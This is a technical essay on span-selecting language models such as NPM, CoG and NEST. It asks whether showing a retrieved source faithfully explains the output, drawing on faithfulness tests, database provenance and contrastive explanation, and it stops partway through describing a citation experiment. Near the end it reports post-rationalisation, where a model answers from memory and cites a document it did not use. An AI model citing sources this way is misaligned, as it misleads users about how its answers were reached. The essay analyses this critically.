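# Is a Retrieved Span a Faithful Explanation of a Language Model's Output?

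## How does a language model answer by retrieving a span?

A span-selecting model is a language model whose output, or part of it, is a span, which is a run of consecutive words copied from one place in a document. The documents form a reference corpus, a stored collection of text such as English Wikipedia. Most language models instead compose an answer piece by piece from a fixed list of words and word fragments, and nothing in the answer points to a particular text. A span-selecting model uses a trained neural network to rank candidate spans. It can display the sentence its words came from, so some researchers regard it as a model that explains itself. But that sentence doesn't show how the network ranked the spans, so whether it counts as an explanation depends first on how the model selects them.

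### Scoring a fixed vocabulary

An ordinary language model processes text as tokens, each a common word or a fragment of a rarer one. Its vocabulary is the full list of these tokens. Most span-selecting models build on GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model predicts one token at a time. It turns the text so far, called the prefix, into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. It also stores a vector of the same length for every token in the vocabulary.

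To measure how well a token fits, the model takes the dot product of the two vectors: it multiplies the first number of one by the first number of the other, the second by the second, and so on, and adds up the results. The dot product of (1, 2) and (3, 1) is 3 + 2 = 5. A larger dot product means a better fit. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. With $h$ for the prefix vector, $v_w$ for the vector of token $w$, and $V$ for the vocabulary, the probability that $w$ comes next is

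$$p(w \mid \text{prefix}) = \frac{\exp(v_w \cdot h)}{\sum_{w' \in V} \exp(v_{w'} \cdot h)}.$$

If a vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax would give them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model picks a token, adds it to the prefix and repeats the process.

An encoder is a network that turns text into vectors. Most modern encoders are Transformers, neural networks in which the vector for each word depends on the words around it. For example, "cheap" can get one vector in a bargain hunter's review and another in a complaint about shoddy goods. The network computes these vectors using millions of internal weights, which training adjusts to improve its predictions. Whatever those weights determine is called parametric, as opposed to what the model looks up in a store of text.

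In *Retrieval Is Accurate Generation*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) describe an ordinary language model as matching a prefix against candidate tokens. A deep network encodes the prefix, while each token's vector comes from a lookup table. Span selection keeps the matching but changes how the candidates are represented.

### Filling a blank from a corpus

Min, Shi and colleagues (2022) removed the vocabulary softmax in *Nonparametric Masked Language Modeling*. Their model, NPM, can fill a blank in a sentence only with words that occur in its reference corpus.

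Before any query arrives, the encoder computes a vector for every token in the corpus, in context, mapping the tokens $c_1, \dots, c_N$ to vectors $\mathbf{c}_1, \dots, \mathbf{c}_N$. Storing a vector for every possible span would take far too much space, since a paragraph of 100 tokens already contains 5,050 spans. NPM therefore stores only the token vectors and represents a span by the vectors of its first and last tokens. Even so, the index for English Wikipedia, at 810 million tokens, took up 1.4 terabytes of disk.

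The query is a sentence with a blank, such as Min and colleagues' example, "Hagios Demetrios is located in ___." NPM replaces the blank with two special marker tokens and runs the sentence through the same encoder. The vectors at the first and second markers become the start vector, $\mathbf{q}^{\text{start}}$, and the end vector, $\mathbf{q}^{\text{end}}$, which NPM uses to find where a suitable span begins and ends.

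A nearest-neighbour search then finds the $k$ corpus tokens most similar to the start vector and, separately, the $k$ most similar to the end vector. (Min and colleagues set $k$ to 4,096 for classification tasks.) Similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the square root of the number of entries in each. In the example, the corpus holds a passage about the Church of Saint Demetrius that ends with the words "the patron saint of Thessaloniki". The city's name is rare enough to take up four tokens. The start vector is most similar to the first of these tokens and the end vector to the last, so the answer is the span from the first to the last. An older fill-in-the-blank model would have needed the length of the blank, four tokens, to be specified in advance. The words next to the span describe the saint's patronage and do not state where the church stands.

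The search for starts and the search for ends run independently, so NPM still has to put spans together and compare them. It collects every span, up to a maximum length, that begins at one of the retrieved start tokens or finishes at one of the retrieved end tokens. Then it chooses the string $v$ with the highest total score:

$$\hat{v} = \underset{v}{\arg\max} \sum_{i \le j \,:\, c_{i:j} = v} \Big( \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(\mathbf{q}^{\text{start}}, \mathbf{c}_i)\big) + \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(\mathbf{q}^{\text{end}}, \mathbf{c}_j)\big) \Big)$$

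Here $c_{i:j}$ is the span from the $i$-th to the $j$-th token of the corpus. The sum runs over every place where exactly the string $v$ appears, so the model selects the string with the highest total score across those places.

The paper's appendix, which describes the computation in practice, gives a slightly different formula. It adds the two similarities before taking the exponential, which is equivalent to multiplying the two terms in the bracket. This can change which span ranks first, because a poor match at either end lowers the whole product, whereas a span with an excellent start and a poor end can still have the highest sum.

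### Training the encoder

Retrieval works only if the encoder places a blank close to the words that belong in it. Min and colleagues started from RoBERTa large, an encoder with 354 million weights that had learned to fill in hidden tokens, and trained it further, without human labels, on 13 billion tokens of Wikipedia and news text.

Each training step loads a batch of 512 text sequences. The procedure looks for a span that turns up in more than one of them, such as "the Seattle Seahawks", and hides it in one sequence behind the two markers. It then adjusts the weights so that the start marker's vector moves towards the first token of "the Seattle Seahawks" in the other sequences and away from all the other tokens there. Methods of this kind are contrastive: they pull matching pairs together and push everything else apart. If $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the vector of the start marker, training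 tries to make the following quantity small:

$$-\log \frac{\sum_{\mathbf{y} \in Y^{+}} \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(\hat{\mathbf{x}}, \mathbf{y})\big)}{\sum_{\mathbf{y} \in Y^{+} \cup\, Y^{-}} \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(\hat{\mathbf{x}}, \mathbf{y})\big)}$$

The set $Y^{+}$ contains the vector of the first token from each other occurrence of the same string in the batch, and $Y^{-}$ contains the vectors of all the remaining tokens in the other sequences. The fraction is again a softmax, with corpus tokens in place of vocabulary entries. A matching term does the same for the end marker.

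The objective therefore rewards the encoder for matching the hidden words to any identical string, whether or not the text around that string supports them. Min and colleagues reduced the problem by filling each batch with sequences from the same document, which makes two copies of a span more likely to share a context. This helps on average, but training doesn't check whether a source is evidence for an answer.

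Min and colleagues call NPM "nonparametric" because the range of possible outputs grows with the corpus. The name can mislead, and they repeat an older caution that it does not mean a model without parameters. The corpus determines which strings are available, while the model's 354 million weights determine every vector, for both the query and the corpus, and therefore the ranking. NPM's scorer, which consists of the encoder and the similarity function, is as parametric as any part of an ordinary language model.

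Keeping the text outside the weights lets an operator replace the corpus without changing the encoder. In tests from 2022, replacing a 2019 copy of Wikipedia with a 2022 copy, without retraining, raised NPM's accuracy from 2.9% to 17.5% on facts that had changed or appeared in between. NPM can fill only a single gap, and Min and colleagues left generating running text to future work.

### From one blank to running text

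In *Copy Is All You Need*, Lan, Cai and colleagues (2023) describe the Copy-Generator (CoG), a model that writes by repeated copying. Its two encoders have 248 million weights in total. The prefix encoder, a GPT-2 model, turns the text so far into a vector $q$. The phrase encoder processes the source documents ahead of time. It starts from BERT, a pretrained network that takes in the words on both sides of each token. A "phrase" in this paper is a span of any length. As in NPM, a phrase gets its vector from its first and last tokens. CoG passes each through a small extra network and joins the two results end to end.

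The product is a phrase table, which lists each span in the source documents with its location and its vector $p_k$. At each step CoG scores the candidates by dot product:

$$p(k \mid \text{prefix}) \propto \exp(p_k \cdot q)$$

This is the vocabulary softmax with spans as the entries. The table also keeps ordinary tokens for when no phrase fits, and a separate document search first cuts it down to a manageable size. Lan and colleagues give an example in which CoG continues the prefix "The Dune film was released" with a fluent passage drawn from several sources. CoG copies a phrase giving the date and place of release, then one about the film's reception. It takes "Before", "that" and a comma from the ordinary tokens, and finishes with a copied clause about a festival premiere. Most copied pieces are much shorter than those in the example. When CoG always took the top-scoring candidate, 58%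 of them were single words.

Each row of the phrase table represents one occurrence of a phrase. If the same four words appear in two documents, they get two rows with different vectors, because the phrase encoder also encodes the surrounding text. Unlike NPM, which selects a string, CoG therefore selects a specific occurrence in the corpus.

Lan and colleagues made training examples by cutting each document into pieces from left to right, always taking the longest piece that also appears in another document. That other document supplies the correct phrase vector. The training objective is contrastive, like NPM's, and trains the prefix vector to score higher with the correct phrase than with the other phrases in the same source document or any vocabulary token. A second objective, next-token prediction, preserves the model's ability to write without copying. In 2023, human graders compared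 continuations of 100 prompts and preferred CoG's in 48% of cases and a fine-tuned GPT-2's in 28%.

Cao and colleagues' model skips the preliminary document search and looks for the next phrase directly in an index of 137 million phrases from Wikipedia. To limit the index to that size, they parsed the text and kept only complete grammatical units of two to ten words, excluding the very common and the very rare. The prefix encoder is again GPT-2. The phrase encoder comes from DensePhrases, an earlier phrase-retrieval system. Cao and colleagues froze the phrase encoder and trained only the prefix side, since any change to the phrase encoder's weights would have meant recomputing the whole index.

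Cao and colleagues change the model's training targets as training proceeds. A sentence can be divided in many ways, and each piece may occur in thousands of documents, so training requires a choice of which phrase to copy and from which source. They first make this choice with heuristics, using grammatical units and two off-the-shelf measures of similarity between contexts. After that, the model revises its own targets. For the prefix "Go right for the top when you", the heuristic target might be "want". The model retrieves its highest-scoring phrases from the whole index, discards those that do not match the true continuation, and adopts the highest-scoring remaining phrase, perhaps "want to make things happen", as the new target. The paper describes this as a move from imitation to the model "reinforcing its own preferences". This is an efficient way to train, but it means that a phrase's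 source depends partly on which one the scorer already ranked highest.

Cao and colleagues reported in 2024 that accuracy on OpenbookQA, a set of elementary science questions, rose from 23.47% for a fine-tuned GPT-2 to 36.27% for their model. Each question has four options, so the baseline did no better than guessing. In this test, the model ranked the given options instead of copying out an answer. It scored each option by its total probability, summed over all the ways of assembling it from phrases and tokens. Accuracy also varies greatly with the training setup. Cao and colleagues measured CoG at 35.47% on this benchmark, while a later group that trained on a smaller dataset got 24.29%.

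### Mixing and reading

Many systems retrieve text without selecting a span as their output, and two designs are easy to confuse with the models above.

Interpolating models blend two probability distributions. The standard example is kNN-LM, which Khandelwal and colleagues introduced in 2020. It stores a vector for every context in a corpus along with the token that came next there. At each step it looks up the stored contexts closest to the current one, turns their next tokens into a distribution $p_{\text{kNN}}$, and mixes this with the prediction $p_{\text{LM}}$ of an ordinary language model:

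$$p(w \mid \text{prefix}) = \lambda\, p_{\text{kNN}}(w \mid \text{prefix}) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}(w \mid \text{prefix})$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.2, the retrieved contexts give some token a probability of 0.5, and the language model gives it 0.25. The mixture gives the token a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.3, and two thirds of that comes from the language model's weights. Both sources therefore contribute to the token's probability, even when the same token appears in a retrieved document.

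Min and colleagues put CoG in this family, though it fits poorly. CoG does keep a vocabulary, but it uses no mixing weight and selects each piece of output from one list that has phrases and tokens as separate entries. Each piece is therefore either a phrase copied from a known place or a vocabulary token, and only the copied phrases fit the span-selecting label.

*Nearest Neighbor Speculative Decoding for LLM Generation and Attribution* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a harder case, NEST. NEST computes a mixture like the one above, with a weight that varies according to how decisive the retrieval scores are. It picks a token from the mixture and, if retrieval looks reliable enough, copies the words that follow that token in the corpus. Then it checks the copied words one by one against the mixture and cuts the span off at the first rejection. The user sees a real span with a real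 source, but an ordinary language model, with up to 70 billion weights in the experiments, helped determine where the span began and stopped. *CoCoLex* (2025), a broadly similar method for legal text, copies tokens from the documents in its prompt and uses a confidence measure to shift the balance between copying and free generation.

In retrieve-then-write systems, retrieved passages influence the output without supplying its words. The most common version places the passages in the prompt and lets an ordinary model write the answer. RETRO, the model in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021), builds retrieval into the network itself. It splits text into chunks of 64 tokens and conditions each chunk on passages retrieved for the chunks before it. In both cases, the final prediction is a softmax over a fixed vocabulary. Li and colleagues write that passages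 in a prompt only "softly" bias the output, so the answer may not follow them. Unlike a copied span, a citation under such an answer therefore doesn't show where the wording came from.

### Prototypes from 2024 to 2026

Work on span selection has continued, mostly at small scale. *Generation with Dynamic Vocabulary* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) simplified CoG by computing each phrase's vector from its words alone. The phrases then behave much like ordinary tokens and are easy to add to an existing model. But two occurrences of the same words get the same vector, so the scorer cannot rank one source above another. Liu and colleagues tested the method on two small models, GPT-2 and TinyLlama. They left Cao and colleagues' system out of their comparison because its code was not available.

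*Flow of Spans* (Xue, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces FoSS, the most direct successor to CoG. FoSS keeps CoG's two encoders but changes the training. The same sentence can be built from many different sequences of spans, and CoG learns from only one of them. FoSS explores many ways of dividing the same text by using generative flow networks, which train a model to produce outputs with probability proportional to a reward. The reward combines one network's estimate of fluency with another's estimate of how human the text looks, and neither estimate concerns the source of a span. The largest version of FoSS uses GPT-2 XL. *Flow of Spans* also reports the lower OpenbookQA score for CoG.

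In *Kathleen Writes*, Fountzoulas (2026) added copied phrases to the output of a very small model, with about 3 million weights. The text came closer to human writing on a statistical measure of form. Surprisingly, switching off the model's own scoring of the candidate phrases made no measurable difference. Phrases from a larger, unfamiliar corpus did not help either. This seems at odds with the easy corpus swaps of NPM and CoG, though a model this small may be unable to use unfamiliar text.

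*kNNProxy* (2026) summarises findings that kNN-LM, an interpolating model, helps more with tasks that depend on memory and recurring patterns than with multi-step reasoning. kNN-LM also needs a lot of storage. *MLP Memory* (2025) cites nearly 500 gigabytes for the datastore of one standard research corpus, and it replaces the datastore with a compact network that imitates the retrieval step. This saves space, but it also removes the stored text to which anyone could trace a prediction.

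Span-selecting models remain research prototypes. The papers that introduce them report benchmark experiments but no public service, and most of the generators among them are still built on GPT-2. Cao and colleagues called their system "just a proof-of-concept" and said it lacked a way to search much larger corpora and training to follow instructions.

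## What would a faithful explanation of a retrieved answer have to show?

When NPM answers "Thessaloniki", it can display the passage about Saint Demetrius that supplied the word. A reader might accept the passage as an explanation because it looks relevant, even if it doesn't accurately describe how the model arrived at the word. Researchers in natural language processing use different names for how convincing an explanation is and how accurate it is.

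### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. They warn that a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, may give legal weight to reasons that played no part in the prediction.

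Testing whether an explanation helps people doesn't measure its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words a model supposedly relied on. When the model is right, the system highlights random content words, and when the model is wrong, it highlights random punctuation. Users would make better decisions with this system because they would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model worked. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) therefore treats utility, meaning whether an explanation helps users achieve their goals, as a third quality.

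People can't judge faithfulness by inspection either. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They would hold a model described as "inherently interpretable" to the same tests as any other. They also argue against a yes-or-no verdict, because every explanation simplifies and so misdescribes the model on some input. It is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is for a given task or kind of input.

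### Testing an explanation by deleting text

The usual tests of faithfulness delete part of the input and measure how the prediction changes. Two of them come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the snippets of text that support each answer. These snippets are called rationales. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that a model $m$ gives to its predicted class $j$ for the input $x$. Let $r$ be the rationale that the model or an explanation method picks out, and $x \setminus r$ the input without it. Then

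$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being positive, and the explanation highlights "a joy from start to finish". Without that phrase the probability falls to 0.35, and this drop of 0.55 is the comprehensiveness score. With only that phrase the probability is 0.85, and this drop of 0.05 is the sufficiency score. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

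These scores can differ from human judgments. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, DeYoung and colleagues compared two ways of finding the important words: attention, a set of weights inside the network, and LIME, which changes the input many times and fits a simple model to the results. The attention weights matched the human rationales better, at 0.244 against 0.208 for LIME. But their comprehensiveness was 0.036, barely above the 0.029 for randomly chosen words, while LIME scored 0.213.

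Both tests delete words from the model's input, but a retrieved span comes from the corpus. The tests become too easy to pass if they delete text from the corpus instead. Suppose a model that can only copy gives the winning span a probability of 0.4, and the span's words occur nowhere else in the corpus. Deleting the span reduces the probability of that answer to zero, because the model cannot output words that the corpus lacks. Comprehensiveness is therefore 0.4, as high as it can be. Deleting every other span instead makes the softmax give the remaining one a probability of 1, however poorly it fits the query. Sufficiency is then 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, as low as it can be. A scorer that ranked spans at random would do just as well. The tests confirm that the output depended on the span being available, but they don't show why it ranked first.

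### When the tests disagree

Even in their original setting, the two tests can conflict. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) showed in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that accepted criteria can rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. In one of their cases, a toy model has four input features and a score of 20 when all four are present. One explanation selects features 2 and 3, and the other selects 3 and 4.

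| Selected features | Score with only these | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without these | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 7 | 13 | 5 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 | 14 | 1 | 19 |

Sufficiency favours features 2 and 3, which keep a slightly higher score on their own. Comprehensiveness favours features 3 and 4, because features 1 and 2 achieve almost nothing without them. (Dividing every score by 20 turns them into probabilities and leaves the rankings unchanged.)

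Both calculations are correct. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the tests disagree because a set of features is ambiguous on its own. It could mean that the output depended on these features, or that they would have been enough to support it. Whoever evaluates the explanation has to decide which meaning matters for its intended use. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's earlier complaint, in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), that the requirement of faithfulness is "vague and incomplete".

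Shanklin and colleagues limit their argument to selected features and importance scores, but it also applies to retrieved spans. The passage about Saint Demetrius could be shown as the source of the word, as the reason the model chose that word over others, or as evidence that the answer is true.

### Explanatory and causal faithfulness

"Faithful" also covers two relations between an explanation and an output. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, call an explanation explanatorily faithful if it reflects the model's decision-making process. Causal faithfulness also requires the prediction to depend causally on the explanation. The model must therefore produce the explanation first, as when it writes out its reasoning and then answers. A citation added after the answer is written cannot be causally faithful.

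Siegel and colleagues had written reasoning in mind, so a retrieved span fits their scheme awkwardly. The stored passage exists before the answer, and the answer depends on it because the model copies its words, so the span meets the extra condition for causal faithfulness. That doesn't make it fully faithful, because explanatory faithfulness requires a description of how the scorer compared the passage with others, and the passage doesn't contain one.

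Siegel and colleagues also argue that a useful explanation must leave out factors that made no difference. An earlier test inserts a word into the input and, if the model's answer changes, checks whether the new explanation mentions the word. A model could pass every time by repeating its whole input as the explanation. Siegel and colleagues therefore measured whether explanations mention influential words more often than uninfluential ones, using a correlation in which 0 means no relationship. They ran both tests on Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta. Its explanations failed the earlier test less often on commonsense questions (24.1%) than on sentence pairs (29.3%), but the correlation was also much lower on the commonsense questions (0.083, compared with 0.411). The explanations of the commonsense answers tended to be long and to repeat much of the question, so they mentioned the inserted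 words whether or not those words mattered.

A displayed paragraph has a similar weakness. It may contain the words that made the encoder rank the span highly, but it also contains many that had little effect, and nothing marks which words are which.

### Four facts to explain

A request to explain a retrieved answer could concern any of these:

1. where the words came from;
2. why the model chose this string and not another;
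3. why it chose this occurrence and not another occurrence of the same string;
4. whether the source supports the answer.

Displaying a source is clearly relevant to the first. Database research and the philosophy of explanation help show how much it can contribute to the others.

### Where, why and how in a database

A database query also takes stored data and returns some of it, and its users often want to know where a result came from. Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001), in *Why and Where*, distinguished two kinds of provenance. Where-provenance consists of the locations from which a query extracted a piece of data. Why-provenance consists of the source data that influenced whether the result exists at all. A later survey, by Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, also covers how-provenance, which records how the source rows combined to produce the result. They illustrate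 all three with a table of three rows:

| Row | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| $t_1$ | 1 | 2 |
| $t_2$ | 1 | 3 |
| $t_3$ | 4 | 2 |

A plain query copies out every row. A second, matching query copies out a row if the table contains a row with the same value in column A, and a row counts as a match for itself. Both queries therefore return all three rows, but the provenance of the output row (1, 2) differs:

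| Provenance of (1, 2) | Plain query | Matching query |
|---|---|---|
| Where the value 1 came from | column A of $t_1$ | column A of $t_1$ and of $t_2$ |
| Why the row is in the result | $\{t_1\}$ | $\{t_1\}$, $\{t_1, t_2\}$ |
| How the query derived it | $t_1$ | $t_1^2 + t_1 \cdot t_2$ |

Each set in the "why" row is a witness, a group of source rows that guarantees the result. In the "how" row, a plus sign separates alternative derivations and a product joins rows used together. The matching query can derive (1, 2) by matching $t_1$ with itself, which gives $t_1^2$, or with $t_2$, which gives $t_1 \cdot t_2$. You can recover the why-provenance from the how-provenance, but not the reverse.

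Provenance depends on the query, so someone who saw only the table and the result could not tell which provenance was correct. Similarly, two retrieval scorers could return the same span from the same corpus in different ways, and their displays would look identical.

The location shown with a retrieved span is where-provenance. Why-provenance goes further but is still narrower than the everyday meaning of "why", because it lists the rows involved and not the rule that selected them. That rule is in the query, where anyone can read it. In another example from Cheney and colleagues, the travel company HarborCruz appears in a result because it lists a tour of type "boat" and the query asks for that type. A span-selecting model uses a scorer in place of this condition, and the scorer's rule consists of hundreds of millions of weights.

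Another difference is that Cheney and colleagues mostly define provenance for monotone queries, in which adding rows to the database can never remove a result. A search for the best match isn't monotone, because adding a passage that makes "Athens" score higher removes "Thessaloniki" from the output. A closer comparison is a query that returns the rows of one table that are missing from another. Cheney and colleagues describe an early form of why-provenance called lineage, and for this query the lineage of a returned row includes the whole second table, since the row is in the result only because nothing in that table matches it. By analogy, the lineage of a top-ranked span would include every span that it beat.

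### Why this and not that

People who ask why something happened often want to know why it happened rather than something else. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen calls the set containing what happened and its alternatives the question's contrast class. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, calls what happened the effect and the alternative the foil. A question that names the foil is a contrastive question, and a good answer to it depends on the foil. For example, if the sprinter Johnson took steroids, this explains why he, rather than Christie, won only if Christie didn't take them too.

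Lipton proposes that an explanation of a contrast must cite a cause of the effect that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. He defends this against a more permissive account from the philosopher David Lewis, which requires only a cause of the effect that would not have been a cause of the foil. Lewis explained why he went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford by saying that Monash had invited him. Lipton asks us to suppose that Oxford had invited him too. The Monash invitation would still have caused the visit to Monash and would not have caused a visit to Oxford, so it meets Lewis's condition, but it clearly doesn't explain the choice.

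Appearing in the corpus is like receiving an invitation. If the corpus contained "Thessaloniki" but not "Athens", the source passage would explain why NPM answered "Thessaloniki" rather than "Athens". But the corpus, English Wikipedia, contains both. On Lewis's account, the Saint Demetrius passage would still explain the choice, since it contributed to "Thessaloniki" and would not have contributed to "Athens". Lipton's account implies that it would not, because "Athens" has passages of its own. Lipton seems right here. Since both cities were available, the explanation must identify what made "Thessaloniki" score higher.

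Lipton (1990), in *Contrastive Explanation*, argues that a cause can explain an event even if nobody can explain the cause. A retrieved passage can therefore explain where a word came from without any account of how the passage came to rank first. But explaining the choice between Thessaloniki and Athens requires that account, because the ranking determined the choice.

Lipton's account also leaves open what to do when the effect and the foil differ in several ways at once. Two passages in a corpus usually differ in topic, wording and length, and their vectors differ in hundreds of entries. A list of these differences would explain the choice only if it showed which of them changed the scores.

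### What the Thessaloniki passage can answer

The passage about Saint Demetrius is a good but perhaps incomplete answer to where NPM got the word "Thessaloniki". NPM ranks strings by their total score, so every retrieved passage that contains the word contributes, and showing only one passage leaves out the rest. CoG selects a single occurrence, so its source is more definite.

The choice of string is harder to explain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that NPM finds "Thessaloniki" in two passages that contribute 5 and 4 to its total, and "Athens" in one passage that contributes 7. "Thessaloniki" wins by 9 to 7, although "Athens" has the best single match. How-provenance would record the sum 5 + 4 and show that neither passage could have won alone. A reader who saw only the passage worth 5 could not tell this. Even the full sum would not explain why the encoder gave each passage its score.

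An explanation of why the model chose one occurrence of a word needs another occurrence of the same word as its foil, perhaps in a sentence that actually gives the location of the church. The copied words are identical, so a preference between the two can only come from the surrounding text and how the encoder represents it. The displayed passage gives only one side of this comparison. Some models, such as the one by Liu and colleagues, have no such preference, so something other than the scorer must determine which source to display.

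Readers can check whether the source supports the answer without knowing anything about the scorer, because support depends on the text and the world. Here the support is weak, because it relies on a city being likely to have a church named after its patron saint. A different passage might have stated the location outright, and the scorer might still have ranked it first for an unrelated reason, such as a shared rare name. Readers would then have good reason to believe the answer while knowing little about how the model chose it.

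## Why might span selection be thought to explain itself?

Many explanations of a neural network come from a separate procedure that runs after the network has answered, so the explanation and the answer can come apart. A span-selecting model seems to avoid this problem, because the text that it shows as its source contains its answer. Its explanation would then be faithful by construction, meaning that faithfulness follows from the model's design and needs no test. In full, the argument runs as follows:

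1. The model copies its output from the reference corpus.
2. Nothing else produces the output.
3. The source on display is the one that the model copied.
4. The source is therefore a faithful explanation of the output.

This argument is a reconstruction, and researchers usually assert only parts of it. Min and colleagues write that NPM fills a blank "solely" from a text corpus, which amounts to saying that the model copies and nothing else contributes. Li and colleagues argue that NEST's references are accurate because the text is "directly taken from the corpus". Cao and colleagues go furthest by describing their model as interpretable.

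The argument has some force. An ordinary language model spreads a fact across weights that it also uses for other things, whereas with a copying model, a reader can open the document that supplied the words and an operator can delete it. But the conclusion also requires assuming that identifying where an output came from is enough to describe how the model reached it, and that assumption is missing from the list.

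### A diagnosis and two senses of "cheap"

Cao and colleagues aim to improve the "interpretability and factuality" of language models by retrieving phrases instead of generating tokens. They reason that anyone can trace a retrieved phrase to its source, which makes the output more accountable. Their case study is a multiple-choice question from Med-USMILE, a dataset drawn from American medical board examinations. In the question, a 16-year-old girl has no friends, makes excuses to avoid family dinners and prefers to read alone. Her thinking is organised, but she shows little emotion. The options are schizoid personality disorder, antisocial personality disorder, schizophreniform disorder and autism spectrum disorder.

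When the model reaches the end of the question, it retrieves the phrase "Schizoid personality disorder" from a passage that describes a lack of interest in social relationships and a solitary lifestyle. This creates a one-step path from the question to the correct answer, which adds to that answer's probability. Cao and colleagues point out that the passage closely fits the description of the girl. They write that phrases like this one help the model select answers, "thereby showcasing the interpretability of our model".

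The passage does fit, and a reader could use it to check the diagnosis, but that doesn't show that the fit made the phrase rank highly. The model also retrieved "Schizotypal personality disorder", from a passage about social isolation, anxiety and odd behaviour. That disorder wasn't among the options, so the model never had to choose between the two. If it had been writing freely, a reader might well have asked why it gave one diagnosis rather than the other, and could not have found out by comparing the two passages.

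The case study is also a single success on a test where the model did badly. The model scored 25.69% on Med-USMILE, and 24.80% when Cao and colleagues switched phrase retrieval off. Guessing among the four options gives 25%. The example shows what a helpful retrieval looks like, but it's weak evidence that retrieval usually worked this way.

Min and colleagues give a similar demonstration with the word "cheap". To classify a review, they add the sentence "It was ___" and check which kind of word fills the blank, with "awesome" counting as positive and "broken" as negative. One review uses "cheap" to mean inexpensive and another to mean badly made. RoBERTa, the ordinary encoder from which NPM was developed, classified both as positive. NPM classified both correctly by retrieving contexts that used "cheap" in the same sense as the review.

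In a second example, "torch" refers to a group of infectious diseases in one text, a tool in another and a software library in a third. RoBERTa assigned all three texts to the topic of health, while NPM assigned them to health, travel and computers, respectively. NPM adds up scores for labels as it does for strings, so any one retrieved context may have contributed only a little to the label, even though it is easy to read as the reason for it.

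Min and colleagues also compared the vectors for the two senses of "cheap" and found that they were very similar in RoBERTa but dissimilar in NPM. This comparison is better evidence about how the model works than the retrieved contexts are, because it concerns the encoder. It shows that the encoder separates the two senses, but not which words in the reviews it uses to do so.

### Claims about origin

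Most researchers who build such systems claim only that users can trace the output. Lan and colleagues recommend quoting the original source, especially for long phrases, but their concern is copyright. Li and colleagues present attribution as one of NEST's most important features. Depending on the model and task, 33.2% to 95.5% of the tokens in NEST's answers came from the corpus, in stretches averaging 3 to 28 tokens. Li and colleagues warn that an answer can still contain factual errors if retrieval finds the wrong text.

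*SILO Language Models* (2023) applies the idea to legal risk. The model is trained only on permissively licensed text, and riskier text stays in a separate datastore, from which the model retrieves using kNN-LM's method. The paper claims that this design supports "sentence-level data attribution" and lets data producers opt out by having their text removed from the datastore. Both claims concern which text the model can use and where it came from.

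The phrase "by construction" appears in this literature with a narrower meaning. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) uses it for an earlier method that copies spans from sources and writes connecting text between them, which yields quotations "by construction". This claim is reasonable, since a program that copies a string will output that string, but it doesn't explain why the program picked those spans.

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, describe the datastore of kNN-LM as an explicit memory, in contrast to what a model stores implicitly in its weights. In one retrieval they examined, several stored contexts shared the words "impact on the" with the text being continued, but the model gave almost all the weight to the most relevant context. To test whether simple word matching would work as well, they combined the language model with one that predicts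 from short runs of preceding words. This improved perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only about 0.2 points, whereas kNN-LM improved it from 18.65 to 16.12 on the same benchmark. They concluded that the learned representation was necessary. Much of the benefit of the explicit memory therefore comes from the network that searches it.

*GenerationPrograms* (2025) distinguishes corroborative attributions, which identify a source that supports a statement, from contributive attributions, which explain how and why a source led the model to its output. A copied span is a partial contributive attribution because it identifies a source that contributed but doesn't explain how or why the model selected that source over others.

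### What copying adds to a citation

Many systems don't provide even a partial attribution of this kind. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) reviewed 134 papers on generating text with evidence. Among the approaches that used outside sources, 18% wrote the answer first and searched for evidence afterwards. Another 58% retrieved sources before writing, but Schreieder and colleagues note that this doesn't link statements to sources unless the designers add a mechanism to do so.

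Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, describe how such a mechanism can go wrong. Suppose a model has learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany. It might answer from memory, then find a retrieved document that agrees and cite it. The citation would be correct, but the document would have played no part in the answer. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. It is hard to detect because a model that had used the document would produce the same answer and citation.

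They tested Command-R+, a model with 104 billion weights that the company Cohere trained to write answers with citations. The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real users' questions with answers in Wikipedia, and the model received five passages for each. The test had three steps:

1. The model answered a question and cited its sources.
2. The researchers took a short statement that had a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and appended it to a different document.
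3. The model answered the same question again, with the altered document among its sources.

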